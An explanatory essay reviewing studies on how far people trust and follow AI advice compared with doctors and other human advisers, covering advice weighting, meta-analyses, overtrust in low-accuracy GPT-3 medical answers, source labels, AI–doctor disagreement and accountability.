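Suppose a patient guesses that two medicines seriously harm 10 in every 1,000 people who take them together. A doctor says 50, and the patient revises the guess to 20. The weight on the doctor's advice is (20 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.25. If another patient starts with the same guess, gets an estimate of 50 from a chatbot, and revises to 30, the weight is 0.5. The second patient relied on the chatbot twice as much as the first relied on the doctor, regardless of how much trust either patient reports.

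The best weight to give advice depends on how accurate each party is. Suppose the patient's and the adviser's errors are independent, neither tends to guess too high or too low, and the patient is typically off by 20 and the adviser by 10. The patient will then do best with a weight of 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8. If they were equally accurate, the best weight would be 0.5. On average, people move about 40% of the way toward the advice. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026) describes a recent study that found people still use good advice less than they could. A low weight on a chatbot's advice therefore doesn't show distrust of AI unless people give human advisers more weight.

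People's stated trust in an AI system only roughly predicts whether they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between the two was 0.425, so stated trust accounted for only 18% of the variation in how far people followed the system's recommendations. People who trusted the system less made more use of the underlying evidence. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that people can also accept an AI system's advice despite having reservations about the system.

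### When people prefer AI advice

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), one of the largest meta-analyses on this subject, combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 people. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable than humans and personal treatment seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50).

The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual responses vary. If people rate their trust in AI at 4.5 out of 7 on average and their trust in doctors at 5, and the standard deviation is 1, then d is −0.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve and someone picks one rating of AI and one of a human at random, a d of 0.27 means the AI's rating will be higher about 58% of the time. With a d of −0.50, the human's rating will be higher about 64% of the time and the AI's about 36%.

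Checking whether two medicines interact seems suited to AI because it mostly requires knowing many facts. But a patient with kidney disease may feel that their case needs personal attention, and so be more likely to prefer the doctor. These preferences depend on how capable the AI seems, so patients may wrongly prefer either one.

Results also vary widely around these averages. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* estimates that 80% of new studies in which AI seems more capable and personal treatment unnecessary would fall between −0.14 and 0.67, once eight outliers are removed, so some would still find a preference for humans. All the articles in the analysis date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. Many are about robots, hiring software or self-driving cars.

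*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades to examine how attitudes to AI have changed. It found a modest average aversion to AI (d = −0.21), which was smaller in more realistic studies and had almost disappeared in the most recent years, especially in judgements of AI's competence. Responses to robots were the most negative, whereas in the other meta-analysis the preference for AI, where it occurred, was stronger for robots than for software. Neither average reliably predicts how a patient will treat a chatbot on their phone.

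### Judging advice and acting on it

People seem more open to AI advice when they don't have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separated people who only evaluated advice from people who had to decide whether to follow it. Those who only evaluated it showed no significant preference, but those who had to decide generally preferred human advice. For example, people rated health plans from AI as highly as plans from humans, but were more likely to adopt the plans from humans. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision had little to do with the person's own life.

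Most medical experiments on trust in AI and human experts ask healthy volunteers to rate answers to other people's questions. These volunteers may accept a chatbot's answer about two medicines more readily than a patient who is about to take them would.

High trust ratings may also have no effect on behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and said how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92), but average donations did not differ statistically significantly between the groups. They were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

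One possible reason is that the chatbot and the human advisers recommended nearly the same thing. When they suggested an amount, the chatbot averaged £36.70 and the humans £35.90. The chatbot wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with the humans' 65, and affirmed people's plans more often, which may have helped its ratings.

The human advisers in this experiment were ordinary participants, so the results don't show that people trust a chatbot more than a doctor. Only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed their adviser was human, though the main results were the same in that group. Decisions about donations also have no correct answer. Someone asking about two medicines has a stronger reason to defer to an adviser, and might be more affected by whether the adviser is a human or an AI.

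Most experiments record a single decision, but people often consult a chatbot many times. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies with 1,351 people. In the first study, experienced participants tended to recommend the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. If patients judge sources in the same way, they could favor one that correctly answers dozens of questions about headaches and colds, despite a small chance that it gives a disastrous answer about a dangerous drug combination.

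### Doubtful answers that people trusted

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 300 people, on how well laypeople judge medical answers. The researchers collected 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". Based on these judgments, the researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. An answer was generally classed as low accuracy if most of the physicians said "maybe" or "no", so answers in that group were doubtful but not necessarily false.

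In a question similar to the two-medicines case, someone asked whether medical marijuana would interact badly with two blood pressure medicines and a pacemaker. The doctor first corrected the question, explaining that pacemakers don't "perform" heartbeats, then wrote that there was no trial data and no basis for thinking the combination healthy. GPT-3 replied in smooth sentences that research was limited, that marijuana can interact with other medicines, and that the person should consult a healthcare provider. Neither answer settled the question, but a layperson could easily find GPT-3's more helpful.

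In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

In the second, 96 people rated answers without knowing the source. Shekar and colleagues report these averages:

| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
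| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (out of 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The accurate AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' on the first three measures. The low-accuracy answers scored about the same as the doctors' on all four, and the small differences in their favour could be due to chance. People were therefore about as willing to follow low-accuracy advice from GPT-3 as advice from a doctor.

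Nobody knew which answers came from AI, so this result doesn't show that people trust AI as much as doctors. It shows that the text alone gave them little help in spotting the doubtful answers. The comparison also put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they had typed short replies averaging 47 words, some of them clumsily worded, and people found these harder to understand than the AI's. In a consultation, a doctor could have asked what the patient meant and explained her answer again.

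GPT-3 is older than ChatGPT, and current models would get far more of these questions right, so the 44% figure is a poor guide to their performance. People probably still have trouble noticing errors. Newer models write at least as fluently, and Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that people were still poor at telling which persuaders had made inaccurate claims.

### What a label changes

People can judge the same answer differently depending on who they think wrote it. In Shekar and colleagues' third experiment, 100 people rated answers randomly labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels made little difference overall, but people trusted accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. The doctor label had no clear effect on trust in low-accuracy AI answers.

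With only about 33 people for each label, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) found a clearer effect when they showed people identical medical advice with different labels. More than 2,000 people took part, according to MDLinx's *Study shows people place little trust in medical advice*. If the label mentioned AI, people rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it, even when the label also mentioned a doctor. Chen and Cui (2025) found that patients trusted doctors who used AI-assisted diagnosis less than doctors who explicitly avoided it. A doctor who tells her patient that she checked the two medicines with a chatbot may therefore lose some of the patient's trust, even if the check improved her advice.

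Labels may affect how physicians rate answers too. In Shekar and colleagues' study, six physicians who didn't know whether AI or a doctor wrote each answer rated the two sources about equally, while three who did know rated the AI answers lower. That suggests a bias against AI, but the groups were small, and the difference could come from who was in each one.

Labels are only part of the explanation, because experts and AI systems also write differently. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, separated the effects of labels and writing style in an experiment with 285 American adults. They wrote each piece of financial advice in three styles: neutral and analytical like an AI assistant, structured like a certified financial planner, and chatty like an online forum. The facts, figures, recommendation and main reasoning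 stayed the same.

When the advice had no label, people rated the expert style above the AI style on 8 of 10 measures, including trust and willingness to rely on the advice. The largest difference was in how well the advice seemed to fit the person's situation (d = 0.60), although both versions recommended the same thing for the same reasons. Correct labels added little to these differences. But people rated the overall quality of AI-style advice higher when it was labeled as an expert's than when it had no label (d = 0.47). Kapadia and colleagues treat this comparison as descriptive, so it is weaker evidence than the other results.

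Shekar's participants preferred the AI's answers to those of hurried doctors, while Kapadia's preferred "expert" answers, written in a carefully composed style, to the AI's. People in both studies seem to have been responding to the writing, which helps explain the opposite results. Writing style is a poor way to identify an expert, because a language model can imitate an expert's style on request. A pharmacy chain could gain trust by instructing its chatbot to write like an experienced pharmacist, without making its answers any more accurate.

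### When an AI disagrees with the doctor

Patients may also hear from both sources. In *When AI Disagrees*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 135 American adults an online session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", who recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment. Participants could then get a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed with Dr. Alex.

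Tutella (2026) reports in *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, a Penn State news article, that a doctor's recommendation became more credible when an AI agreed with it. When the AI disagreed, people became more uncertain about the medical question and more inclined to think the doctor lazy. Uncertainty increased especially strongly among people who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

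Dr. Alex was a chatbot playing a doctor, which let the researchers give everyone a similar session. The effects appeared only among people who found him human-like. The experiment shows how people react to a simulated doctor they have just met, but a patient who has known a real doctor for ten years might react differently.

Patients can reasonably lose some confidence in a doctor's answer when a competent second source disagrees. It is less reasonable to conclude that the doctor is lazy, since inviting a second opinion makes it easier for others to catch her mistakes. If patients penalise doctors for this, doctors will have a reason to consult AI systems privately or keep quiet about any disagreement. One of the researchers, S. Shyam Sundar, suggests that doctors should instead explain why the AI might differ, for instance because its data came mostly from patients unlike the one being treated.

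### What people say about their trust

Interviews can show what people mean when they say they trust a chatbot. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) asked 24 people who regularly used AI for emotional support to keep diaries for two weeks, and then interviewed them. All 24 mentioned convenience, and one wrote of the chatbot that "it's there whenever I'm in trouble". Most also worried less about privacy and other people's reactions than they would have with a person.

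Users' trust in the chatbot grew as its personalised replies made it feel familiar. It also depended on how they thought the system worked and how much control they felt over the conversation. These reasons differ from the goodwill or commitment that philosophers look for in trust between people. Some users saw the absence of another person as an advantage. A doctor can be held responsible for her advice, but she can also disapprove of her patient. Someone embarrassed about how much they drink may therefore find it easier to tell a chatbot, which matters because alcohol could make their medicines dangerous. Users who believe chatbots are more private may be wrong, however, since the provider can keep a written record of everything they type.

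These participants already used AI for support at least once a week, so they were likely to think well of it. For *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) studied a broader group, interviewing 68 students and teachers at a high school and surveying 934 adults. The survey answers fell into three related kinds of trust: in what the AI can do, in how attentively it responds, and in whether its answers can be understood and checked. People who used AI more often tended to trust it more, but Lai and colleagues stress that people may use a chatbot because it is convenient while remaining cautious about its answers.

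In the interviews, people also brought up privacy, institutional accountability and the stakes of the task. Lai and colleagues treated these as considerations surrounding trust and left them out of their measure. A survey using that measure could therefore find high trust among people who worry that nobody will answer for the chatbot's mistakes. Lai and colleagues also cite interviews about health apps in which people distinguished confidence in an app's output from trust in the company behind it.

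### Whether accountability changes reliance

There is little direct evidence on whether people rely less on advice that no one is accountable for. In the closest survey experiment, researchers asked 3,000 American adults to imagine that an AI system at a medical facility had diagnosed their rash. Each person chose which of two versions of the visit they trusted more, according to NEJM Clinician. The versions differed in whether a clinician was present, how the AI performed compared with clinicians, who had vetted it and what data it was trained on.

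Accuracy mattered most. *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2026) reports that the presence of a clinician made people 18.4% more likely to choose a visit. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration and national and local certification also increased trust, according to the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*.

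People wanted a clinician there even though the descriptions covered the AI's accuracy separately. They may value having somebody answerable, but they may also expect a clinician to catch the AI's mistakes or be kinder. To isolate accountability, researchers would have to give people the same advice with the same stated accuracy, and vary only whether a named person or company had promised to investigate errors and pay for any harm. If people gave the advice more weight because of the promise, they would be treating accountability as a reason to believe it.

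In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), an AI assistant corrected a human adviser in a simulated academic advising session. The corrections had no clear effect on participants' trust in the AI, and the participants' trust ratings suggested that they still held the human responsible. But the researchers never asked about responsibility directly, and every correction the AI made was right, so the experiment can't show whom people would have blamed for an AI's mistake.

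In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) found that when someone followed advice to act selfishly, people shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI (average scores of 37.8 and 35.7). The difference was small relative to the variation in individual scores, with a d of about 0.08. People also didn't punish the person who acted selfishly any less when the advice came from a human than when it came from an AI. However, these are judgements about blame after the event, whereas a patient choosing between a doctor and a chatbot has to decide whom to believe before anything has gone wrong.
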